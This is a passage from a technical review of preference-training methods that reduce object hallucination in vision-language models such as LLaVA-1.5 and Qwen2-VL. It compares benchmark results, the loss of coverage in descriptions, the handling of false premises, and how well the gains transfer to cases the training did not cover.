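In *P2-DPO*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) try to solve both problems together. They object that human corrections and planted errors produce pairs that differ only in their text, and that most of these pairs are off-policy. In their method, the model writes both answers itself, and the answers differ because it was shown something different for each.

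1. To make a pair about detail, the researchers use the model's attention to find the most relevant region of the picture. The model writes the preferred answer with the picture and an enlarged view of that region, and the rejected answer with the region partly erased. Training then uses the original picture.

2. To make a pair about robustness, the model writes the preferred answer from the clean picture and the rejected answer from a noisy copy. For the preferred answer, the researchers also favour words that become more probable when the picture is clean. Training then uses the noisy copy.

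Another term, the calibration loss, trains the model to assign the preferred answer a higher probability with the enlarged view than with the region erased. Like mDPO's image term, it compares the probability of the same answer under different visual inputs.

The researchers scored how well different pairs matched what the untrained model would write, with large negative values meaning a poor match. The human-corrected pairs in RLHF-V averaged −58.5, compared with 12.4 for the new detail pairs and 45.6 for the robustness pairs. A good match should make pairs easier to learn from, but the model has less to learn from pairs it already gets right, so Yu and colleagues give those pairs less weight.

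Each part of the method contributed to the result. On AMBER, another benchmark of image descriptions, the untrained model hallucinated in 36.4% of its responses and the fully trained one in 29.3%. The rate was 33.1% without the calibration loss, 34.7% without the detail pairs and 33.6% without the robustness pairs.

But a model may not need the image to learn from a pair, even if the pair was made by changing the image. Once the two answers are written, the main part of the loss is ordinary DPO with a single picture. If answers written from erased or noisy pictures tend to be vaguer, or to contain typical guesses, the model can learn to avoid that kind of writing without using the image. The calibration loss blocks changes that don't depend on the image, but a model could satisfy it by detecting the extra view or the erased patch. Training on the same pairs with the pictures removed, as Wang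 and colleagues did with Silkie, would show how much of the gain depends on the image.

The robustness pairs raise a separate problem, because they teach the model to give the clean picture's answer when it sees only the noisy one. If the relevant detail is still faintly visible, this is useful perception training. If the noise has destroyed it, the pair rewards the model for stating something it cannot see, when it should rely on its prior or abstain. The image term in mDPO has the opposite effect, making an answer less probable when the image no longer contains the evidence for it. Zhang and colleagues report that their trained model gave correct answers about pictures that people found hard to recognize, which could reflect either better perception or better guessing.

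## What does preference training improve, and what does it cost?

Preference training makes models much less likely to mention objects that aren't in the picture they're describing. Several recent methods cut the share of descriptions containing such an object from about half to around 4%. Part of the reduction comes from mentioning fewer objects overall, and some trained models also do worse on general questions. Only some studies report how much of the picture the descriptions still cover, and in those studies the largest reductions in hallucination came with a loss of coverage.

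### What the benchmarks count

Most studies use some of the same four benchmarks. Two of these benchmarks draw on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs in which people have labelled 80 kinds of object.

| Benchmark | Task | What it counts | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | Say whether an object is in the picture | Correct answers, as an F1 score that penalizes both false claims and missed objects | COCO |
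| Object HalBench | Describe the picture in detail | Mentions of absent objects | COCO |
| AMBER | Describe the picture, or answer yes/no questions about it | Mentions of absent objects, objects covered, correct answers | Its own labelled set |
| MMHalBench | Answer 96 varied questions | GPT-4's grades and the share of answers with hallucinations | Open Images |

The usual error rate for descriptions is CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance:

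CHAIR = absent objects mentioned ÷ all objects mentioned

On Object HalBench, researchers also report the share of descriptions that mention at least one absent object. *AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark that needs no language model as a judge. According to *Attention Reallocation* (2025), AMBER has 1,004 samples and four measures for descriptions. CHAIR and Hal correspond to the two rates on Object HalBench. Cog counts absent objects that people might also wrongly expect, and Cover is the share of objects in the picture that the description mentions. Only Cover is designed to show how much a description leaves out, so a description that mentions no absent objects gets a perfect score on the other three, however little it covers.

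### Human corrections in 2023

In *RLHF-V*, an early success, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had people correct about 1,400 answers from Muffin, an open model. They then trained the model with a version of DPO that gave the corrected passages five times the weight of the rest. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers.

The share of Object HalBench descriptions that mentioned an object not in the image fell from 50.5% to 12.2%. On 146 samples that people checked for every kind of hallucination, the rate fell less, from 74.7% to 55.5%. Yu and colleagues had also trained the model on VQA v2, which alone lowered this second rate to 65.1%, so half of the drop did not come from preference training.

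GPT-4's rating of the answers' informativeness on MMHalBench rose from 33.4 to 40.0, but scores for detailed description and complex reasoning on another benchmark fell by four to six points.

Yu and colleagues also examined whether models hallucinate an object more often in scenes where it is typical, such as a car in a street. LLaVA-1.5, another open model, hallucinated common objects at a rate 9.2 points higher in typical scenes than across all pictures. For the model trained on corrections, the increase was only 1.7 points, which the researchers took as a sign that the model had learned not to over-generalize.

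The relative increases suggest otherwise. Averaged over the four scenes tested, LLaVA-1.5's rate rose from 21.8% to 31.0% and the trained model's from 3.9% to 5.6%, both increases of about 43%. A model would show the same pattern if it had become more reluctant to mention any object but still associated cars with streets as strongly as before. This evidence is only suggestive, because Yu and colleagues did not start from LLaVA-1.5.

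### Larger reductions without human labels

By 2025, researchers were getting larger reductions from pairs that software had labelled. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, noticed that LLaVA-1.5 mentioned more absent objects and fewer real ones as its descriptions went on. Removing an absent object from the second sentence also made later ones less likely. Their method, SENTINEL, therefore builds its pairs one sentence at a time:

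1. The model writes several candidates for the next sentence.

2. Two object detectors look for every object mentioned. A sentence counts as hallucinated if both detectors fail to find one of its objects, and as clean if both find them all.

3. A clean sentence becomes the preferred answer and a hallucinated one the rejected answer.

4. The clean sentence joins the description, and the process repeats.

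Lim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning with Your Own Voice*, had the model correct whole descriptions instead. In their method, AVES-DPO, detectors and larger vision-language models check the objects, attributes and relationships in a description. The model then removes the errors and adds missing details to keep the corrected answers from becoming too simple. Training favours the corrected description over the original.

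In *DA-DPO*, Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) kept an existing set of 180,000 pairs but changed how much each pair affects training. They found that ordinary DPO fits the easy pairs, in which the better answer is obvious, and learns less from the hard ones. DA-DPO uses two other models to estimate how easy each pair is, and limits how much the easy pairs can change the model.

The table compares these methods with HII-DPO, which builds on SENTINEL's sentence-by-sentence approach (Yang, Guo and colleagues, *HII-DPO*, 2026). All results are for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, released in 2023. ScienceQA consists of science questions with images, and MME adds up scores on a range of perception tasks.

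| Method | Training data | Object HalBench descriptions with hallucinations (%) | AMBER descriptions with hallucinations (%) | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENTINEL | 8,600 pairs | 52.7 → 4.3 | 35.5 → 14.6 | VQA v2: 78.5 → 78.4; ScienceQA: 66.8 → 69.2 |
| AVES-DPO | 5,200 pairs | 51.4 → 12.2 | 32.5 → 12.6 | MME: 1,456 → 1,491 |
| DA-DPO | 180,000 pairs | 54.7 → 39.7 | 36.4 → 28.0 | GQA: 62.0 → 59.8; MME: 1,511 → 1,407 |
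| HII-DPO | Pairs from 8,000 photographs | 52.7 → 4.0 | 35.5 → 13.5 | VQA v2: 78.5 → 77.8; ScienceQA: 66.8 → 68.6 |

Each study ran its own tests, so the rows are not a fair ranking. Peng and colleagues reported 4.3% for SENTINEL on Object HalBench, but Yang and colleagues got 5.5% and Lim and colleagues got 12.6%.

Preference training reduced general ability in some cases but not in others. Ordinary DPO on the 180,000 pairs lowered accuracy on GQA from 62.0% to 45.3%, and most of DA-DPO's benefit came from avoiding that loss. AVES-DPO raised the smaller LLaVA-1.5's score on MME but lowered the 13-billion-parameter version's score from 1,528 to 1,364. Lim and colleagues suggest that the larger model became more conservative and drew less on its general knowledge. That could explain its lower score on recognizing celebrities, but its biggest drop, from 132.5 to 72.5, was in reading text in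 images, which depends much less on outside knowledge.

Training and test images also tend to come from the same source. Lim and colleagues trained on COCO photographs, which Object HalBench also uses. Both Peng and colleagues and Yang and colleagues used Visual Genome, whose photographs come from COCO. HII-DPO focuses on the 80 kinds of object that CHAIR counts and takes some of its synonyms from the original CHAIR work. A model could do well on such a test by becoming cautious about those words, so the results are weaker evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar objects and scenes.

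### Removing the object that a model expects

HII-DPO, from February 2026, comes closest to training directly against a prior. Its name refers to "hallucination-inducing images", which Yang and colleagues make by hiding an object that the rest of the scene suggests:

1. An object detector finds, for example, the sink in a photograph of a kitchen.

2. The researchers mask the sink and run the detector again, repeating this until it no longer finds one.

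3. The model that they want to train describes the masked picture ten times. They keep the picture if at least five descriptions mention the missing sink.

The model then writes alternative sentences about the masked picture. Training favors sentences that mention only detectable objects over those that mention an absent one. Choosing pictures that fool the model reduces hallucinations. When the researchers masked objects at random and skipped the third step, 9.3% of the trained model's descriptions on Object HalBench contained hallucinations, compared with 4.0% for the full method.

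Yang and colleagues used the same procedure to build a benchmark, Masked-Object-Hallucination (MOH). It has about 800 masked COCO photographs, each of which fooled every model in a varied group. Typical cases are a bathroom without its sink, a waterfront without its boat and a railway without its train. One task is to answer a direct question about whether the missing object is visible, and the other is to describe the photograph.

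| Model | Says the missing object is there when asked (%) | Mentions it in a description (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 52.2 → 28.1 | 68.6 → 18.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 69.5 → 43.8 | 67.9 → 17.5 |
| Qwen2-VL 2B | 4.1 → 4.7 | 59.0 → 15.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 3.6 → 2.2 | 47.0 → 17.4 |

Before training, Qwen2.5-VL almost always denied that the missing object was there when asked directly, but it mentioned the object in nearly half of its descriptions. Training therefore had little room to improve its direct answers and mostly changed its descriptions. The model either began to check what it wrote or just mentioned fewer expected objects.

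MOH cannot distinguish these possibilities, because it tests only for missing objects. The right answer to every direct question is "no", and a model that described nothing would get a perfect score on the second task. A fairer test would mix in the original photographs and count how often the model still reports a sink that is there.

### Two ways to stop mentioning the sink

Yang and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain why their training works, and the same argument explains its possible drawback. When the sink in a picture is masked, a model can learn to give the right answer by getting better at detecting that the sink is missing, which improves its use of evidence, or merely by weakening its prior that a sink is present.

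Suppose the model's prior odds for a sink in a kitchen are 9 to 1, and the masked picture favours "no sink" by 5 to 1. The table shows two changes that would have the same effect on this picture. The last column is for a different kitchen, in which an unclear shape makes a sink 1.5 times more likely.

| | Probability of a sink, masked picture | Probability of a sink, unclear picture |
|---|---|---|
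| Before training | 64% | 93% |
| Better perception: the masked picture now favours "no sink" by 81 to 1 | 10% | 93% |
| Weaker prior: the odds before looking are now 5 to 9 | 10% | 45% |

If nine in ten kitchens have sinks, the model with the weaker prior will now leave out many sinks that are there. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a weaker prior can hurt when a model has to fill gaps with common sense. They also count learning to recognize masked regions as better perception, though that skill would be of little use on ordinary photographs. The model also improved on Object HalBench, whose photographs are unaltered, so it learned more than how to spot masks.

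Their warning about over-correction concerns a variation on the method. They added mDPO's comparison of images to SENTINEL's training data, with the masked photograph as the damaged one. The hallucination rate fell from SENTINEL's 5.5% to 1.5% on Object HalBench and from 38.8% to 8.6% on MOH descriptions. But accuracy dropped from 78.4% to 77.0% on VQA v2 and from 69.2% to 67.9% on ScienceQA.

According to Yang and colleagues, preference training can penalize the correct parts of a description along with the wrong ones. If a description mentions a woman, a stove and a sink, and only the sink is masked in the picture, training makes the whole description less probable, including the parts about the woman and the stove that are still true. The model learns to write shorter, less detailed descriptions and to say little about unclear regions. They also suggest that the training may erode knowledge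 that had helped the model answer general questions when the picture alone was not enough.

Both explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them is limited. The paper gives no figures for the length or coverage of the descriptions, and the losses on general tests were small. Earlier methods that compare images caused larger losses. In the same study, one of these methods, mDPO, scored 47.3% on TextVQA, a test of questions about writing in pictures, compared with 58.2% for the model without preference training.

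### Saying less without seeing more

A model can lower its hallucination rate without making more use of the image, by becoming stricter about which objects it mentions. Suppose a picture contains 14 objects and a model mentions ten, three of which are not there. Its error rate is 30%, and it covers half of the picture's objects. After training, it mentions only the four objects it identified with the highest confidence, all of them correctly. Its error rate falls to zero, but its coverage falls to 29%.

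Peng et al. and Yang et al. leave AMBER's coverage score out of their main results. Lim et al. and Qiu et al. include it for their own methods and several others, such as HA-DPO (2023) and oDPO, which uses masks to focus training on particular objects. All of these methods are applied to LLaVA-1.5 7B.

| AMBER descriptions | With any hallucination (%) | Mentions that are wrong (%) | Objects covered (%) |
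|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, as Lim and colleagues measured it | 32.5 | 7.1 | 50.5 |
| Untrained, as Qiu and colleagues measured it | 36.4 | 7.8 | 51.0 |
| DA-DPO | 28.0 | 4.3 | 57.4 |
| oDPO | 25.1 | 4.6 | 53.4 |
| mDPO | 24.5 | 4.4 | 52.4 |
| HA-DPO | 19.7 | 7.2 | 33.6 |
| SENTINEL | 14.6 | 2.9 | 43.7 |
| AVES-DPO | 12.6 | 3.3 | 40.8 |

HA-DPO reduced hallucinations mostly by making the model mention fewer objects. The share of descriptions containing a hallucination fell by more than a third, but the share of mentioned objects that were wrong fell only slightly.

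SENTINEL and AVES-DPO did better than that, because they also cut the error rate per mention by more than half. But they lost a lot of correct information, and combining the last two columns gives a rough estimate of how much. For every 100 objects in the pictures, the untrained model mentioned about 50, plus four that were absent. After AVES-DPO, it mentioned about 41, plus one or two that were absent. That removed nearly two-thirds of its false mentions and a fifth of its true ones, or about four true mentions lost for each false one avoided. For SENTINEL, the figure is just under three.

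The error rate per mention fell, so the trained models must have dropped incorrect mentions at a higher rate than correct ones. But the untrained model may already have been less certain about the dropped objects. If so, the training taught it to leave out objects it was uncertain about, without improving its perception.

AMBER's yes/no questions help to separate the two, because a model cannot avoid them by writing less. AVES-DPO raised the smaller model's accuracy on these questions from 78.8% to 82.3%, with the largest gain on questions about relationships between objects. The 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy stayed at 80.4%. The share of its descriptions with hallucinations fell from 31.0% to 17.6%, but coverage also fell, from 51.3% to 40.4%. Its descriptions therefore seem to have improved mostly because the model became more cautious.

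### Fewer errors without less detail

Some methods cut errors without this loss of coverage. In the table, mDPO and oDPO lowered the error rate per mention by more than a third while coverage rose slightly. DA-DPO raised coverage by over six points. Caution alone cannot reduce errors and raise coverage together, so these models must have become better at choosing which objects to mention, whether by using the image more or by guessing better.

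But the result depends on the starting model. When Qiu and colleagues applied DA-DPO to LLaVA-OneVision, a newer model, its coverage of the objects fell from 74.8% to 64.1%, and the share of its descriptions with a hallucination fell from 70.4% to 51.8%.

Peng and colleagues offer a different kind of evidence that SENTINEL does not make descriptions poorer. They had GPT-4o-mini rate 300 descriptions for detail on a scale from zero to ten, and the average rose from 8.21 to 8.32. Lim and colleagues measured a drop in coverage, but the two findings may both be right, since a description can give more detail about fewer objects. A detail rating is therefore no substitute for counting what the model left out.

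Better scores on demanding visual questions would be more convincing, and *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (Nam and Jeong, 2026) reports some. In its method, ViPSy, the model being trained describes a photograph several times, and an image generator draws a new picture from each description. A larger model notes which objects appear in both the photograph and the new pictures. The model being trained uses these notes to write candidate answers, and the larger model pairs the most faithful answer with the least faithful. The model then trains on the pair without the notes, so it has to rely on the photograph alone.

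On LLaVA-1.5 7B, ViPSy lowered the Object HalBench rate from 51.3% to 4.0%. It also raised accuracy on CV-Bench, a test of visual understanding, from 61.9% to 64.4%, and on MMVP from 23.3% to 30.6%. MMVP uses pairs of similar-looking images that differ in some visible detail, so a model can't easily raise its score by writing more cautiously. The test has only 150 pairs, so the gain amounts to about 11 more correct pairs.

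ViPSy's effect was much smaller on newer models. It reduced Nam and Jeong's average hallucination score by 85% on LLaVA-1.5 7B, but by only 12 to 25% on four others, including Qwen2.5-VL 7B. HII-DPO kept more of its effect, lowering Qwen2.5-VL's hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 15.0% to 2.8%. Without a coverage figure, it is unclear how much of that reduction came from the model mentioning fewer objects.

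## Do the gains reach conflicts that the training did not cover?

On current evidence, the gains extend only slightly to other kinds of conflict. Models trained on one kind usually get much better at it, somewhat better at closely related kinds, and little better at anything else. In some experiments, they got worse at the opposite case. Few studies test less closely related kinds, so the evidence is limited.

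### From ordinary photographs to masked ones

Most preference training uses ordinary photographs. The MOH benchmark uses similar photographs with an expected object masked, such as the sink in a bathroom. These images differ only slightly from the training data, but most of the methods lost much of their effect on them. The table shows Yang and colleagues' results for LLaVA-1.5 7B. Re-Align, like mDPO, compares images during training.

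| Training | Descriptions of ordinary photographs that mention an absent object (%) | Descriptions of masked photographs that mention the masked object (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 68.6 |
| HA-DPO | 37.0 | 63.4 |
| Re-Align | 36.2 | 49.0 |
| mDPO | 30.7 | 53.2 |
| SENTINEL | 5.5 | 38.8 |
| HII-DPO | 4.0 | 18.8 |

SENTINEL cut the rate by 90% on ordinary photographs but by only 43% on masked ones. mDPO's reduction fell from 42% to 22%, and HA-DPO's from 30% to 8%. Re-Align had a smaller effect on ordinary photographs but kept nearly all of it on masked ones. HII-DPO, the only method here that trained on masked photographs, did best on them.

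The comparison is rough because the first column counts any absent object, while the second counts only one particular object. The second column may also overstate the methods' gains. The untrained LLaVA-1.5 had made an error on every photograph in MOH, so almost any change to the model would have helped a little.

### The same board under two rules

Md Tanvirul Alam introduced VLM-Fix in *Beyond Perception Errors*, which tests models on the same picture under different rules. Each picture shows the final position in a game of tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Reversi or Dots and Boxes. The prompt states either the usual rule, such as "three in a row wins", or its reverse, and asks who won or who lost. Each game has 300 positions. None are draws, so guessing scores 50%.

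The 14 models tested averaged 67.1% under the usual rules and 52.5% under the reversed ones. GPT-5.2, the best of them, scored 88.0% and 76.4%. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better under the reversed rules.

Reversing the rule always reverses the right answer, so if a model ignored the rule completely, its two scores would add up to 100%. The scores add up to 105% for Qwen2.5-VL 7B (63.1% and 41.8%) and 97% for Molmo2 4B (63.3% and 34.1%), but 164% for GPT-5.2. Pure guessing also gives a total of 100%, but with both scores near 50%.

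The words "winner" and "loser" seem to cause much of the gap between the usual and reversed rules. Replacing them with the invented words "KAP" and "POM" shrank the gap from 14.6 points to 2.3, and adding that KAP meant a favourable outcome widened it again to 12.7. So the models could often apply a reversed rule when the wording did not suggest the usual one.

The models neglect a sentence in the prompt that states an unusual rule. The conflict isn't mainly between an image and a prior, since a gap of 10.6 points remained when a text diagram replaced the picture. VLM-Fix is therefore a useful test of a general disposition, because a model that had learned to weigh evidence against its expectations should also take account of an unusual rule.

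Alam then trained the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL on 8,192 examples, in three separate versions:

1. the usual rules only, for all four games;

2. the reversed rules only, for all four games;

3. both rules, but only for tic-tac-toe and Reversi.

He used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the correct answer, and reinforcement learning, which has the model write several answers of its own and rewards the correct ones.

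Training on one rule improved accuracy on new positions under that rule, but accuracy under the other rule fell below its starting point. Both methods caused this drop, though it was smaller with reinforcement learning. The second version, which is about as direct as training against a prior can be, made the models worse in cases where the prior was right, apparently because they had replaced one habit with another.

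The training data explains why this could happen. If every example uses the reversed rule, a model can answer correctly without reading the sentence that states it. But a model that ignores the rule gets half the answers wrong when the same position appears under both rules with opposite answers. The paired photographs in VQA v2 similarly penalize models that ignore the image.

Training on both the usual and the reversed rules transferred to two games left out of training, Connect Four and Dots and Boxes, improving accuracy under both sets of rules. This is one of the more encouraging results so far, although each new game closely resembles one of the trained games. Connect Four, like tic-tac-toe, depends on making a line, and Dots and Boxes, like Reversi, depends on who has more boxes or discs.

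### Unfamiliar names and drawn legs

Alam also tried unfamiliar versions of the counting questions in VLMBias, the benchmark of altered images, without training the models. One version turned the picture upside down. Another asked the model to count the visible legs but report them as "ITEMs". The table shows the average accuracy of the same 14 models.

| Subject | Original picture and question (%) | Upside down, counting "ITEMs" (%) |
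|---|---|---|
| Animals | 3.6 | 22.2 |
| Logos | 13.9 | 15.7 |
| Flags | 25.9 | 29.0 |
| Game boards | 11.4 | 16.2 |
| All four | 11.6 | 20.7 |

The share of answers that gave the usual number fell from 76.7% to 58.9%. Overall accuracy rose for all 14 models, though the average gain on logos was under two points. For animals, the new wording also adds the word "visible" and drops the word "animal". Adding "visible" probably matters little, since Vo and colleagues' instruction to use only what was visible had barely helped.

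These figures help to interpret the study's other training experiment, in which the same two Qwen models learned to count legs in 8,192 computer-drawn pictures of animals. The birds had one to three legs, and the normally four-legged animals had three to five. The realistic pictures in VLMBias look very different from these drawings, but the conflict is the same. VLMBias adds one leg to each animal, so its birds have three legs and its mammals have five, and the training data included both counts.

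| Accuracy on altered animals (%) | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Original model, upside down, counting "ITEMs" | 1.5 | 20.5 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 34.6 | 21.8 |
| After reinforcement learning | 23.1 | 22.2 |

Training on thousands of drawings helped the larger model only slightly more than turning the picture over and renaming the legs did, so it may have mostly brought out an ability the model already had. The smaller model gained a lot from training and almost nothing from the new wording, so it probably learned something about counting legs.

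Alam concluded that the benefit did not extend to other subjects. Training changed accuracy only slightly on counting questions without a conflict, which suggests that the models had not simply learned to add one to the usual number.

### Questions with a false premise

A prompt can also create the expectation that misleads a model. Asked "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?", a model may describe a logo even though the batter has no cap. Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, built a benchmark called HalluScope to separate this failure from poor eyesight. For each photograph, it asks four questions:

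1. Is an object there that really is there, such as a baseball bat?

2. Is an unrelated, absent object there, such as a statue?

3. Is a plausible but absent object there, such as a baseball cap?

4. What is some detail of that plausible object, such as its logo?

On the half of the benchmark that uses COCO's object labels, Qwen2-VL 7B correctly answered that a plausible object was absent 86.8% of the time when asked directly, but rejected the false premise in only 59.3% of questions that assumed the object was present. For LLaVA-1.5 7B, the figures were 54.6% and 6.3%. The models could often detect that an object was missing, but accepted a question that assumed it was there.

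Some of this is reasonable. People who ask about a cap's logo can usually see a cap, so the question is evidence that there is one. How much weight that evidence deserves depends on how often such questions assume something false.

Khayatan and colleagues' training method, HalluVL-DPO, uses preference pairs about artificially generated pictures. The model writes most of the answers itself, with hints that steer it towards a correct or an incorrect one. The 20,000 training pairs include roughly:

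- 3,300 about questions with a false premise;

- 3,300 about questions with a true premise;

- 4,000 about whether an object is present;

- 6,000 about full descriptions;

- 3,300 "attribute" pairs, in which both answers accept that the object is there but one gets a detail wrong.

The HalluVL-DPO paper compares its method with Antidote, a 2025 recipe that also uses 20,000 pairs: 5,000 for each kind of premise, 2,000 about whether an object is present and 8,000 about descriptions. Antidote's data was not public, so the researchers rebuilt it and ran the recipe with both its original settings and settings they tuned. They also tested a version of HalluVL-DPO that gives more weight to pairs whose answers differ more in meaning.

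| Correct answers on HalluScope (%) | Present object | Unrelated absent object | Plausible absent object | False premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 94.9 | 89.2 | 58.5 | 5.9 |
| With Antidote, original settings | 93.7 | 90.7 | 60.1 | 39.9 |
| With Antidote, tuned settings | 94.9 | 88.3 | 53.9 | 81.8 |
| With HalluVL-DPO | 87.4 | 94.0 | 76.5 | 83.5 |
| With weighted HalluVL-DPO | 84.3 | 95.2 | 81.3 | 84.7 |
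| Qwen2-VL 7B | 93.3 | 96.6 | 85.3 | 58.0 |
| With HalluVL-DPO | 93.4 | 96.1 | 83.3 | 80.4 |
| With weighted HalluVL-DPO | 92.0 | 96.4 | 84.8 | 82.8 |

The gain from the tuned version of Antidote did not carry over to a different form of question. The tuning taught LLaVA to reject false premises about missing objects, but the model did slightly worse than before when asked directly whether the same objects were in the same photographs.

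HalluVL-DPO improved both on LLaVA. Saying "no" more often explains only part of the improvement. The model missed more objects that were there, but its average over present and plausible absent objects still rose from 76.7% to 81.9%. On Qwen2-VL, the same average fell by a percentage point, so the benefit there was limited to false premises.

### When rejecting premises pays off

Another benchmark, CP-Bench, has 750 questions with a false premise and 750 with a true one, so it also measures how often models reject true premises.

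| Premises handled correctly on CP-Bench (%) | False | True |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.5 | 100.0 |
| With Antidote, tuned settings | 78.5 | 70.5 |
| With HalluVL-DPO | 71.2 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 19.2 | 88.0 |
| With HalluVL-DPO | 63.4 | 75.3 |
| With weighted HalluVL-DPO | 75.0 | 69.6 |

After training, LLaVA rejected 71% of false premises and 24% of true ones. If it had only become more likely to reject any premise, it would reject both at the same rate, so it learned to tell them apart to some degree. Whether training improves overall accuracy depends on how common false premises are. Accuracy rises from 50% to 73% if half of all questions have a false premise, but falls from 90% to 75% if only one in ten does. The trained model is more accurate only when more than about 26% of premises are false. For Qwen2-VL, the threshold is 22% with ordinary HalluVL-DPO and 25% with the weighted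 version.

These thresholds treat both kinds of mistake as equally bad. In medicine, for example, an invented finding might be much worse than an unnecessary objection. Still, most questions people ask about their own photographs probably have true premises, so a model with good judgement would need stronger visual evidence to reject a premise there than in a test full of trick questions.

Khayatan and colleagues also showed that the training data can shift this balance. They trained LLaVA on 9,000 pairs of answers, chosen because one answer mentioned an object that the other did not. The preferred answer often denied that an object was present. After training, the model correctly denied the presence of 89.0% of plausible but absent objects, but recognized only 74.7% of the objects that were there.

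### Benchmarks outside the training mix

HalluScope and CP-Bench use the same kinds of question as the training data, though HalluScope uses real photographs. HallusionBench differs more, with yes/no questions that involve misleading, conflicting or incomplete cues. Its score here is the sum of three accuracies, out of 300. HalluVL-DPO raised the score only slightly, from 81.4 to 82.0 on LLaVA and from 151.2 to 152.8 on Qwen2-VL. The weighted version reached 87.8 on LLaVA and 153.6 on Qwen2-VL. Antidote lowered LLaVA's score to 71.6 with the tuned settings and 74.0 with the original ones.

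Visual contrastive decoding, which needs no training, did much better on this test for LLaVA, raising its score to 103.0. The method compares the model's predictions for the original picture and a noisy copy as it generates text. It made almost no difference to Qwen2-VL.

Qwen2-VL kept its general ability, but LLaVA lost some, with its score on MM-Vet, a test of varied visual questions, falling from 38.0 to 34.5. The small gains on HallusionBench may be slightly overstated, because Khayatan and colleagues chose their training settings to maximize gains on hallucination benchmarks. Teney and colleagues had criticized a similar practice in research on VQA-CP.

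To find out which training pairs mattered, Khayatan and colleagues removed one kind at a time while keeping the total at 20,000 pairs. Removing most kinds mainly hurt scores on benchmarks that ask similar questions, but removing the attribute pairs lowered scores on every benchmark. One possible reason is that both answers in an attribute pair describe the object as present. Saying "no" more readily doesn't help a model choose between blue lights and red ones, so these pairs may do more to train it to use the picture.

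### One expected picture and two unexpected ones

*Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, January 2025) introduced ViLP, a benchmark that offers a test of preference training further from the training data. ViLP pairs each of its 300 questions with three pictures. One picture fits the usual answer, and the other two have different, unexpected answers. A soccer ball, for instance, might be round in one picture and ring-shaped in another. Each question follows a statement that hints at the usual answer.

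GPT-4o correctly answered 92.3% of the questions with expected answers without seeing any pictures, but none of those with unexpected answers. With the pictures, it correctly answered 66.2% of the questions with unexpected answers, compared with 98.3% for people.

Luo and colleagues also proposed a training method, Image-DPO:

1. The model being trained starts from an existing photograph and writes instructions for image generators and editors, which produce new pictures.

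2. The same model writes questions and answers about these pictures.

3. The researchers damage a copy of each picture by blurring it, pixelating it or editing its content.

4. Training makes each answer more probable with the intact picture than with the damaged one, much as mDPO does.

The training pictures are not designed to defy expectations, so improvement on ViLP would mean that the training transfers to a new kind of case. The table compares Image-DPO with other preference methods on LLaVA-1.5 7B. Text-DPO is a control that uses the same process to generate pictures and questions but compares two answers instead of two pictures.

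| Training | Unexpected pictures correct (%) | Expected pictures correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.7 | 71.3 |
| SIMA | 27.8 | 68.7 |
| RLHF-V | 29.5 | 75.0 |
| V-DPO | 29.5 | 72.7 |
| EOS | 31.3 | 67.0 |
| Text-DPO | 31.3 | 71.7 |
| HA-DPO | 33.0 | 74.3 |
| Image-DPO | 34.2 | 75.0 |

None of the methods made a large difference. Image-DPO helped most, with 27 more correct answers out of 600. Accuracy on the expected pictures also rose, so the model had not simply learned to avoid the usual answer. The RLHF-V corrections, which had greatly reduced invented objects in another model's descriptions, did not change LLaVA's accuracy on the unexpected pictures. Scores near 30% on 600 questions have a standard error of almost two points, so several of the differences in the table could be due to chance.

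Luo and colleagues also trained the Text-DPO model on damaged pictures, to check whether exposure to them explained the result. That model scored 31.0%, so the comparison between pictures seems to have contributed to the gain. But most of the benefit depended on the opening statement. Without it, Image-DPO raised accuracy on unexpected pictures by only 1.7 points. The training may have improved the model's ability to resist a suggestive statement more than its ability to see unusual things.

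The largest gain in the study, where Image-DPO raised the score of another model, Cambrian-8B, from 8.7% to 20.8%, is probably misleading. Before this training, the model failed to follow instructions, such as the request for a one-word answer, in 62% of cases. Luo and colleagues estimated that it would have scored 47.9% if they had accepted correct answers in the wrong form. Training may only have made the model better at following the format.

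### Does reinforcement learning transfer better?

Some researchers argue that the training method matters more than the examples. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on two tasks, using Llama 3.2 Vision 11B. In one task, the model sees four playing cards and must combine their values to make 24. In the other, it follows directions through real streets by recognizing landmarks. Reinforcement learning started from a model that already had some supervised training, and the table uses that model as the starting point for both methods.

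| Training condition → test condition | Before (%) | After more supervised training (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black cards → red cards | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Streets in New York → streets in other cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |
| Face cards count as 10 → they count as 11, 12 and 13 | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Compass directions → "left" and "right" | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

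In every row, reinforcement learning improved performance and supervised training reduced it. Reinforcement learning also made the model better at reading the cards, whereas more supervised training made it worse. Chu and colleagues suggest that supervised training fitted the many words of reasoning in each example at the expense of the few that named the cards.

The first two rows test changes in appearance, which create no conflict between evidence and prior. For example, a red seven is worth as much as a black one. The change in the value of face cards is closer to the question, because the model must follow a rule in the prompt that contradicts what it practised. Reinforcement learning gained only three points on that change.

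Part of the advantage may also come from feedback. During reinforcement learning, the model could try again after a checker responded to its answer. In a text-only version of the card game, performance under the new rule rose by 6.0 points with ten rounds of checking but by only 0.5 with one.

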